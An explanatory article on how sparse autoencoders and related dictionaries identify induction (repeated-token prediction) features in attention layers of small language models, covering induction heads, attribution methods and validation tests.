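# Sparse autoencoder features for repeated-token prediction in language models

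## How does a language model predict a repeated token, and what is a sparse autoencoder?

Sparse autoencoder features for repeated-token prediction are directions in a language model's internal activity that become active when a particular token is likely to come next because the same sequence occurred earlier in the text. Researchers study them in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic worked out how small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) copy from earlier text, and they named the component responsible the induction head. Sparse autoencoders, which the field adopted a little later, are auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into thousands of parts, many of which a person can label. Since 2024, researchers have trained them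 on the layers that contain induction heads.

### What copying is worth

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Suppose the text is A B C D A B C D, where each letter stands for a randomly chosen token. Nothing in the text helps predict the first half. But once A appears again, the model can predict B because B followed A earlier, and then C and D in the same way. This inference is called induction.

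A model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A random guess over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of 1/50,000, so the loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. On random tokens, every model's loss averages at least this much per token in the first half of the sequence. A model that copies perfectly has almost no loss on B, C and D the second time they appear.

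### Inside an attention head

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of a transformer. Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a list of numbers representing the token at that position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in different parts of it. The layers of neurons, called MLP layers, process each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the model needs them to copy an earlier token.

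Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and it multiplies the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The attention from $i$ to $j$ is then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_m)}, \qquad q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_j = W_K x_j.$$

This is the softmax function, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. (Working implementations also divide the scores by a constant.) With those weights the head adds the following to the residual stream at $i$:

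$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j.$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines which earlier positions the head attends to. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. The two circuits are separate enough that researchers can record the attention weights on one run of the model, hold them fixed on a second, and study the effect of the OV circuits alone.

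When a text contains token A followed by B, and then A again, a model can predict B by finding the earlier B and copying it. Copying is the easier part. In a one-layer transformer with no neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads had an OV circuit that tended to raise the probability of whatever token the head attended to. Finding the earlier B is harder. In a one-layer model, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and the distance between them. A head can therefore attend to tokens that often follow A in the training data, but it can't identify the token that followed A in this text, because the key at B doesn't include the information that A came just before it.

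### The two-head circuit

A second head, called a previous-token head, supplies that information from an earlier layer. At every position, it attends to the token immediately before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. After it has run, the example looks like this.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | D |

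At position 5, the model has to predict what follows the second A. The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, A, while its keys encode the marks. Only the mark at position 2 matches, so nearly all of the softmax weight goes there. The OV circuit copies the token at position 2, B, into the stream at position 5, which raises the probability of B as the next token. One step later, the current token is B, the matching mark is at position 3, and the model predicts C. Where no mark matches, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the first token of the text and contribute little.

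The head copies only the identity of B, which has almost no effect on where the head attends. This is why the circuit works for tokens that were never adjacent in the training data, and why it needs at least two attention layers.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the idea from toy models to 34 transformers with up to 40 layers. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that induction would predict (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). In every model with more than one layer, such heads formed abruptly early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models also became much better at using context in the same period. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest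 of training.

The change is easiest to see in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Across that window, a model got much better at finishing the name in "The Dursleys", which recurs. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". Copying helps only where repetition is reliable, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens in a context that have already appeared in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If four of ten tokens are repeats and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5.

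Several experiments support this mechanism. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which does what a previous-token head would otherwise do. With this change, one-layer models developed the jump in context benefit, which they otherwise never do. In a replication that appears with the paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety lab Redwood Research replaced the heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Also matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Even in a toy model, then, these rules leave roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution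 unexplained.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model family on which much of the later work relies. In this one, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one. No previous-token mark is involved.

The paper's larger claim, that induction heads account for most of what models learn from context, has much weaker support than the circuit does. In small models without neurons, removing the heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. For the largest models, the paper has no removal experiments and only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each, so the evidence is correlational.

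### The induction score

Researchers find a model's induction heads by giving it a sequence of random tokens, repeating the sequence, and measuring where each head attends. They use random tokens because, in ordinary prose, a head that merely attends to words likely to come next would look much like an induction head. Random tokens remove the statistics that such a head would depend on. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason for using these prompts.

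The induction score is a head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes it out for a sequence of $N$ = 1,000 common tokens that appears twice:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}.$$

Position $N+k$ holds the $k$-th token of the second copy, and position $k+1$ holds the token that came after it the first time. For A B C D A B C D, with $N$ = 4, the induction score is the average of the attention from position 5 to 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. A head that always put all its attention on the right token would score 1. Papers differ in how they build the prompts and average the results. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of 25 random tokens and averaged across ten such prompts. Scores from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable, and ranking heads within one model is more reliable.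 In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) lists heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) among the five with the highest induction scores, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 as the strongest previous-token heads.

A high prefix-matching score describes only a head's QK circuit, so Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two induction heads in their 40-layer model ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. One, which seemed to do literal copying, scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. The other, which helped translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

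### Heads and neurons with several jobs

Attention heads can be hard to interpret because one head may do several jobs. The translating head, for example, copies tokens in random text but behaves differently on real sentences. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) likewise reports that each model it examined has a few heads that seem to copy both single tokens and whole concepts. Researchers call a component polysemantic when it does several unrelated jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic.

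Researchers noticed earlier that a single neuron can also respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are present at a time, because they then seldom interfere with each other.

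Bricken and colleagues also show that responding to more than one situation can make a neuron more useful for prediction, even without superposition. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, although the neuron is harder to interpret.

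Researchers dispute how far this holds for modern models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the old evidence had been misread. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, found that close to 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, where he had managed to interpret 1.7% of neurons in 2023. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. The audits weaken one of the original motives for sparse autoencoders, but they cover neurons and don't change the estimate for attention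 heads.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the neuron or the head with a different unit of analysis. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from somewhere in the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues an encoder first computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i.$$

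The matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero, so most features can be exactly off. A decoder then puts the vector back together,

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one. A feature is one such direction together with its activation $f_i$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

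$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that pushes the network to reconstruct each activation from few features. The directions have fixed length because the network could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to compensate.

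The dictionary is normally much larger than the vector it describes. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them. Recovering 4,096 unknown feature activations from 512 numbers is generally impossible because infinitely many combinations fit, but the problem becomes tractable if the activations are sparse, meaning that only a few are nonzero.

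Sparse autoencoder training does not use the model's predictions, so a feature's effect on the output can serve as an independent check on its label. For the same reason, a feature may reflect a regularity in the data that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

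Two numbers usually summarise an SAE's quality. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation:

$$1 - \frac{CE(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - CE(\mathbf{x})}{CE(\mathbf{0}) - CE(\mathbf{x})}.$$

Here $CE$ is the model's average loss when it runs with the reconstruction, the original activation or a vector of zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. For example, if the loss is 3.0 nats with the original activation, 4.0 with zeros and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 80%. For the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues report an L0 between 3 and 21 and a loss recovered between 76% and 99%, depending on the layer.

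These percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because they are relative to the damage from deleting a layer. If deletion raises the loss by 5 nats, a recovery of 90% still leaves the loss half a nat above the original model's, which is more than the entire context benefit that Olsson and colleagues measured. The percentages are also averages over ordinary text, so an SAE could fail on an uncommon behaviour without changing them much.

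A transcoder is a dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, instead of rebuilding one activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is appealing for studying repeated text because its features need not correspond to individual attention heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 of GPT-2 Small both attend to the right place on random tokens, and their induction scores measure only that. The scores don't show whether the two heads copy the same content, whether either prefers some tokens to others, or what must be true of the preceding text for them to copy. Can the features of a sparse autoencoder show what a head copies and under what conditions?

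## How are induction features found in an attention layer?

A sparse autoencoder can show what a particular head copies only if it preserves the link between each feature and the heads that produce it. Training on the residual stream loses that link, because every head and MLP layer adds to the same vector. Kissane and colleagues therefore trained theirs on the outputs of the heads before the layer adds them together. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (January 2024) first tried the method on GELU-2L, a two-layer model. Their later paper extends it to GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B.

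### The vector that the autoencoder rebuilds

At the current position $p$, head $k$ first computes a weighted sum of value vectors,

$$\mathbf{z}_k = \sum_{j \le p} A^k_{pj}\,\mathbf{v}^k_j,$$

where $A^k_{pj}$ is the head's attention from $p$ to $j$ and $\mathbf{v}^k_j = W_V^k \mathbf{x}_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. Only then does the matrix $W_O$ map the result into the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small each $\mathbf{z}_k$ has 64 numbers. Joined end to end, the vectors of all 12 heads make one vector of 768 numbers, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$, and the attention-output SAE learns to rebuild this vector from a few features.

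Because $W_O$ is a linear map, Kissane and colleagues expect an SAE to find the same features before or after it. Training the SAE before $W_O$ makes it easier to see how much each head contributes to a feature, because the first 64 numbers of the feature's direction belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. They also trained one SAE for the whole layer instead of one per head, since twelve separate SAEs would split up any feature that combines several heads' outputs.

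### Attributing a feature to heads and positions

Write $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$ for the part of feature $i$'s decoder direction that belongs to head $k$. The head attribution score is that part's share of the total length:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,m} \rVert_2}.$$

Consider a hypothetical layer with two heads that each output two numbers, and a feature with the direction (0.96, 0, 0, 0.28). The first two numbers belong to head 1 and the last two to head 2, so the heads' parts have lengths 0.96 and 0.28. Dividing each length by their sum, 1.24, gives scores of 0.77 for head 1 and 0.23 for head 2.

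Because the formula adds lengths and not squared lengths, a head must hold most of the squared length of a feature's direction to get a high score. In a layer of eight heads, such as GELU-2L's, a head with a score of 0.6 holds at least 69% of the squared length, and about 94% if the other seven heads share the rest equally.

Direct feature attribution (DFA) starts from the encoder instead. A feature's activation, before the bias and the ReLU, is the product of its encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ with $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$. This is a plain sum, so it splits by head, and each head's part splits again by the earlier position that it came from:

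$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k \mathbf{w}_{i,k}^\top \mathbf{z}_k = \sum_k \sum_{j \le p} A^k_{pj}\, \mathbf{w}_{i,k}^\top \mathbf{v}^k_j.$$

Suppose the text is A B C D A and the current position is the second A. The invented feature has encoder weights (1, 0.5) for head 1 and (0, 0.5) for head 2. Head 1 puts 0.8 of its attention on B, where the value vector is (4, 0.5), and 0.2 on the first A, where it is (−1, 3). B contributes 0.8 × (4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.4, and the first A contributes 0.2 × (−1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.1. Head 2 attends only to the current token, with a value vector of (2, 1), and contributes 0.5. The following table uses these invented numbers.

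| | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | D (4) | A (5) | DFA by head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DFA by position | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Head 1 accounts for 3.5 of the 4.0, and the earlier B for 3.4. An induction feature should show roughly this pattern, with one induction head and one earlier copy of the predicted token supplying most of the activation. The ReLU doesn't affect this split, because it leaves the activation unchanged whenever the feature is active. DFA treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show that the information came from B but not why the head attended to B.

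The head attribution score is fixed for each feature and can be computed without any text. DFA has to be computed on particular texts, but it measures what activated the feature there. The two methods usually identify the same heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* reports one exception, a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Head 1.5 matters to this feature according to DFA but not according to the decoder weights. The paper calls this an anomaly that isn't fully understood. SAE training doesn't force the encoder and decoder to divide a feature among the heads in the same way.

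### Training and quality

The GELU-2L dictionary has 16,384 features, 32 times as many as the 512 numbers in that model's $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cat}}$. The researchers trained it overnight on a single graphics card, using 2 billion tokens (80% web text and 20% code). Four times during training, they reset the features that had almost never been active. The finished SAE had an L0 of about 12 and recovered about 87% of the loss, but 24% of its features were dead, meaning practically no text activates them.

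Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features in most layers and 49,152 in layers 5 and 7. For Gemma-2B, they trained one SAE, on layer 6, with 16,384 features. Two of them then together examined 30 random live features from each SAE. They counted a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 of the texts that activated it most, and also in texts that activated it less strongly.

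| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% (65–94) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% (82–100) |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% (69–96) |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% (83–100) |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% (58–90) |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% (83–100) |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% (61–92) |
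| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% (58–90) |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% (51–85) |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% (41–77) |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% (58–90) |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% (61–92) |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% (44–80) |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% (47–83) |

With 30 features per layer, the intervals are wide, and most of the differences between neighbouring layers could be due to chance. The percentages also exclude dead features, so 83% of live features in GELU-2L is about 63% of the whole dictionary. The raters were authors on the paper who judged features by eye, and they say they expect errors in both directions.

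Gemma-2B has the worst loss recovered even though its SAE uses four to six times as many features per token as most of the others. The method may work less well on larger models, but the researchers also used a different training loss, different text, and a smaller dictionary relative to the activation size for Gemma. A single Gemma SAE isn't enough to tell which of these differences caused the result.

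### Searching for the whole family

One of the first features the researchers examined in GELU-2L is active when "board" is about to recur. A large share of its decoder weights belongs to head 1.6, an induction head. The researchers guessed that the dictionary held similar features for other tokens and wrote a two-stage automatic search. The first stage uses only the weights and keeps every feature with an attribution score of at least 0.6 to head 1.6. This left 586 features, about 5% of the live ones.

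A feature could belong to head 1.6 and have nothing to do with repetition, so the second stage tests behaviour. The appendix to the paper gives the procedure for each feature:

1. Find the token B that the feature promotes most. The researchers multiply the feature's direction by $W_O$ and then by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the residual stream into a logit (the raw score behind the probability) for every token in the vocabulary. B is the token with the largest positive result.
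2. Draw a random sample of 200 texts that contain B.
3. At the first occurrence of a pair A B, check that the feature is inactive on A.
4. At each later occurrence of A B, check that the feature is active on A.
5. Compute the induction pass rate, the proportion of times that the feature is active where it should be. The feature passes if the rate is above 60%.

The feature has to be active on A because that is where the model predicts B. Step 3 rules out features that only recognise a common pair of words, since these would also be active the first time.

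Of the 586 features, 450 passed (77%). Of 500 comparison features with less than 10% of their weight on head 1.6, 3 passed the same test (0.6%). This large gap is good evidence that the weights of a known induction head are a useful guide to induction features. The count of 450 is not exact, and the researchers call the search a crude proof of concept that likely has many false positives and false negatives.

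This procedure can miss induction features and accept features that are not induction features. The first stage discards any induction feature that two heads contribute to equally, and any that belongs to head 1.4, which also has a partial induction score. The second stage looks only at the most promoted token, so a feature that copies any surname, or any capital letter, could fail because its top token is just one of the many it responds to. A feature that responds to every repeated token, whatever follows it, could satisfy steps 3 and 4, because the test never checks that the information came from the earlier B. The authors note that DFA by source position could check this, but they did not have time to add it during the two-week project.

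The pass rate is also loosely defined. It counts how often the feature is active where it should be, but the appendix doesn't specify how much a feature is penalized for being active at a first occurrence, where it should be inactive.

A separate experiment supports the first stage. Replacing head 1.6's output with its average on 5,120 random texts switched off 443 of the 450 features. This ablation shows that the features depend on head 1.6 to become active. The attribution score didn't guarantee this, because it comes from the decoder, which describes what a feature writes.

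The same team repeated the search in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which has one induction head, 6.9. They selected 158 features by weight, using a lower threshold of 0.5, and 117 of them (74%) passed the behavioural test. None of the randomly chosen controls, all with under 20% of their weight on that head, passed. The pass rate is close to that in GELU-2L, but the family makes up about 0.5% of the layer's dictionary, compared with 2.7% in GELU-2L.

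The number of induction features found depends on the dictionary as well as the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of SAEs their sensitivity to training settings and their poor identifiability, meaning that the data don't determine one correct dictionary. Another SAE on the same layer might divide the same copying behaviour into 300 features or 900. The dictionary is also too small to hold a separate feature for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

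### The same features in other models and dictionaries

Kissane and colleagues report induction features in all three of their models, including Gemma-2B, but counted them only in the two smaller ones. At about the same time, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small and described a "huge feature family" for induction, whose members they recognised by the tokens each feature promotes. Their example feature predicts single capital letters. In a sentence where "WebM" occurs twice, the feature is active on the second "Web" and raises the logit of "M".

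They traced the feature's activation back through the OV circuits to features at the first "M". One feature for the letter M, from the output of the first MLP layer, supplied 35% of the activation, and the next seven supplied another 33%. Most of this passed through head 5.1. Unlike DFA by position, this tracing identifies which information the head copied from the earlier position, here mainly the identity of the token. The example also shows that an induction feature can represent a kind of token as well as a particular one.

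In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic in April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found induction features with both attention-output SAEs and another kind of dictionary, the multitoken transcoder. A multitoken transcoder computes which features are active at each position from the residual stream. It then moves each feature's activation to later positions, using a fixed weighted mixture of the attention patterns of the model's heads, and decodes it there. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues generally prefer this dictionary because it assigns each feature to fixed heads and shows the positions that information leaves as well as those where it arrives.

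The weights in that mixture play a role similar to the head attribution score, except that the dictionary uses them to compute its output. Anthropic trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. The features that performed induction drew mainly on known induction heads, and several often had almost identical mixtures. The transcoders were trained without labels for the induction heads, so this result is a useful check on the method of Kissane and colleagues, who started from a known head and looked for its features.

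In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention layer with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which has many small heads that each write in only one direction. In the open model Pythia-160M, Lorsa has about 6,000 heads per layer, and only the 64 most active contribute at each token. They include induction heads for "you", "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text.

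A Lorsa head has a single attention pattern, so its activation splits over earlier positions without any adding up across heads:

$$z_p = \sum_{j \le p} A_{pj}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is now a single number. With DFA on an ordinary SAE, a large contribution from one position may mix the work of several heads that attended there for different reasons. Automated scoring suggests that Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as SAE features of the same layers. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa did better in 6 and worse in 3, and the other 15 were ties.

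An SAE or crosscoder that reconstructs the residual stream has no head attribution scores, because no part of a feature's direction belongs to a particular head. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) instead relied on behaviour alone to identify induction features. They trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes several sets of activations with one shared list of features, on 32 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B taken during its training. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for every snapshot, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature was present at that time.

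They classed a feature as an induction feature if it was active on the second A of A B … A B, but not on the first, in at least 20 instances within the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. This test is close to Kissane and colleagues' behavioural test but omits their selection by weights. Kissane and colleagues suggested that induction features might be unique to attention layers, since they knew of none in SAEs trained on MLP activations. The crosscoder result doesn't contradict this suggestion, because the residual stream includes the attention heads' outputs.

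Ge, Shu and their colleagues also tested whether such a dictionary captures what a smaller model, Pythia-160M, needs for copying. On repeated random tokens, removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted the model's predictions, and keeping only those features largely restored them.

In the snapshots, features for the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000 of training, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the two-head circuit, in which the induction head depends on the previous-token head. But the induction features appeared surprisingly late. A Pythia step covers about two million tokens, so most of them emerged after roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens, while Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first 5 billion. The models and measurements differ, and the crosscoder covers only one layer, but the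 gap suggests that models learn a general ability to copy well before they develop most of the distinct features that a dictionary can find for the content being copied.

The three follow-ups on GPT-2 and Pythia all come from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University. Each team used its own definition of an induction feature, so their counts can't be compared, but they found induction features in every kind of dictionary they applied to attention or to the residual stream.

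## How can one show that a feature really tracks repetition?

An automatic search covers thousands of features but examines each one only briefly. Before Kissane and colleagues built theirs, they studied one feature in depth, from the SAE on the second and last attention layer of GELU-2L. They labelled it "'board' is next by induction", meaning that the feature is active on the second A in any text of the form A board … A, and that the model uses it to predict "board". Checking this label requires separate tests of when the feature is active, how it affects the output and where its information comes from.

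### When the feature is active

A feature is specific to a pattern if it is active only when the pattern is present, and sensitive to it if it is active whenever the pattern is present. To measure both, researchers wrote a rule by hand that marks each token where "board" should come next by strict repetition, along with some looser cases. They then sorted the feature's activations by strength and checked which fell on marked tokens. Strong activations agreed closely with the rule, but many weak ones fell on unmarked tokens.

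Part of this disagreement comes from the rule. When the researchers read the unmarked texts in the middle of the range, they found loose repetitions of "board" that the rule had missed. They also suggest two causes that they didn't test. The dictionary is too small to hold a feature for every token, so a few features may together stand in for a missing one. And if the model stores features in superposition, some weak interference between them is normal.

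The researchers also weighted each activation by its strength and found that "board" induction accounts for most of the total. This supports the label for strong activations, which change the model's predictions more. But the label often fails for weak activations, and any measure that counts a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero, such as L0, includes them.

To test sensitivity, the researchers looked for tokens that the rule marked but where the feature was inactive. They found 68 in a million tokens and read all of them. Each text contained the pattern, but "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because induction favored another token more strongly. In one block of code, for example, "on" comes before "Board" in one function name and before "Challenge", "Offer" and other words in later names. Most of these names appear twice on the same line, so by the second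 "on" of a line, the nearest earlier "on" is followed by a word other than "Board".

Excusing these misses, however, changes the hypothesis. The feature is now said to be active when "board" came after an earlier A and nothing else in the text predicts the next token better. This description is probably more accurate, but the researchers arrived at it by reading the 68 misses, so those cases can't also confirm it. To test it, they would need a new rule that includes the exception and a fresh sample of text. They would also need to report how many tokens the rule marked, because 68 misses would be few out of 5,000 but many out of 100.

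*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* gives one more measure of agreement, a correlation of 0.50 between the feature's activation and the rule over a million tokens. That looks low for a feature that supposedly matches its label, but even a perfect feature would not reach 1. The rule is either on or off, while the activation varies in strength. Suppose the feature is active on exactly the tokens that the rule marks, with a mean activation of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$ on those tokens. If such tokens are rare, the correlation is approximately

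$$r \approx \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2}}.$$

If the spread of the activations equals their mean ($s = \mu$), this is about 0.71. Some of the gap between 0.50 and 1 is therefore unavoidable, and weak activations on unmarked tokens probably explain much of the rest.

### Ruling out similar labels

Even if a feature's activity agrees with a rule, other labels may fit nearly as well. This feature might respond to any repeated token, not just "board". To check, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on repeated random tokens and recorded the feature at every position. It was active only where "board" was the next token by induction. The test also fills a gap in their automatic search, which a general repetition feature could have passed.

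The feature might instead be active whenever the model confidently expects "board", with or without repetition. To check this, the researchers wrote sentences that make "board" easy to guess, such as "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". The feature stayed inactive, but it became active when they changed the sentence so that "chalkboard" appeared earlier in it. Both versions have the same expected next token and differ mainly in the earlier copy, so comparing them tests repetition more directly than the correlation does. However, the test uses only a handful of sentences, which the researchers wrote themselves.

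### What removing the feature does

The feature's decoder direction raises the logit of "board" more than that of any other token. This is calculated from the weights alone, so it doesn't show that the effect matters on real text. To test that, Kissane and colleagues took every text in a sample of 10 million tokens on which the feature was active, replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, removed the feature and measured the change in loss. Positions where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase in loss.

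The 82% shows where the damage falls but not how large it is. A feature that contributes very little to the model's predictions could score just as high if its small effect were concentrated in the same place. The figure also doesn't show how much of the model's ability to copy "board" depends on this feature, since other features and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct could contribute.

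A feature in this layer can affect the logits directly or through the MLP layer that follows. Path patching separates these routes by removing the feature's contribution along only one of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, removing the direct route raised the loss more often and by larger amounts than removing the route through the MLP layer. "Board" predictions made up 84% of the increase for the direct route, but only 55% for the MLP route. So the label describes the feature's direct effect well and its effect through the MLP layer much less well. The researchers didn't examine what the MLP layer does with the feature.

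### Where the information comes from

Direct feature attribution divides the feature's activation among the heads. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6 explains 94% of the variance, meaning that its squared contributions sum to 94% of the total for all heads. Squaring favours the largest contributor. If only two heads contributed, both positively, a 94% share of the squares would correspond to about 80% of the activation itself, so head 1.6 would still clearly dominate.

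Splitting the activation by source position shows what the head copies. Earlier "board" tokens account for most of the variance, and for more than 99.9% of the variance where the activation is above 5. The head also attends mostly to "board" tokens when the feature is active.

These results would look the same for a head that attended to every earlier "board", whatever came before it. Direct feature attribution can't show whether the model also uses the token before "board", as induction requires. The researchers therefore took a text that activates the feature and corrupted it so that the feature became inactive. They then copied activations between the two versions, one component at a time, and measured the feature's activation. Copying from the corrupted text into the original shows which components are necessary for the feature to activate, and copying the other way shows which are sufficient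 to restore it. The output of head 0.2, a previous-token head, was necessary, as expected from the two-head circuit.

This is the only test in the case study that connects the feature to the mechanism for finding where to copy from, and it used only one text. Patching results can also be hard to interpret. When the researchers studied the feature for questions that begin with "Which", they patched the first MLP layer's output at the word "look". Corrupting it had an effect of about 20%, but restoring it had no effect, and they don't know why.

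Head 1.6 also produces features that predict punctuation and variable names in code, so a feature's dependence on an induction head isn't enough to show that it tracks repetition.

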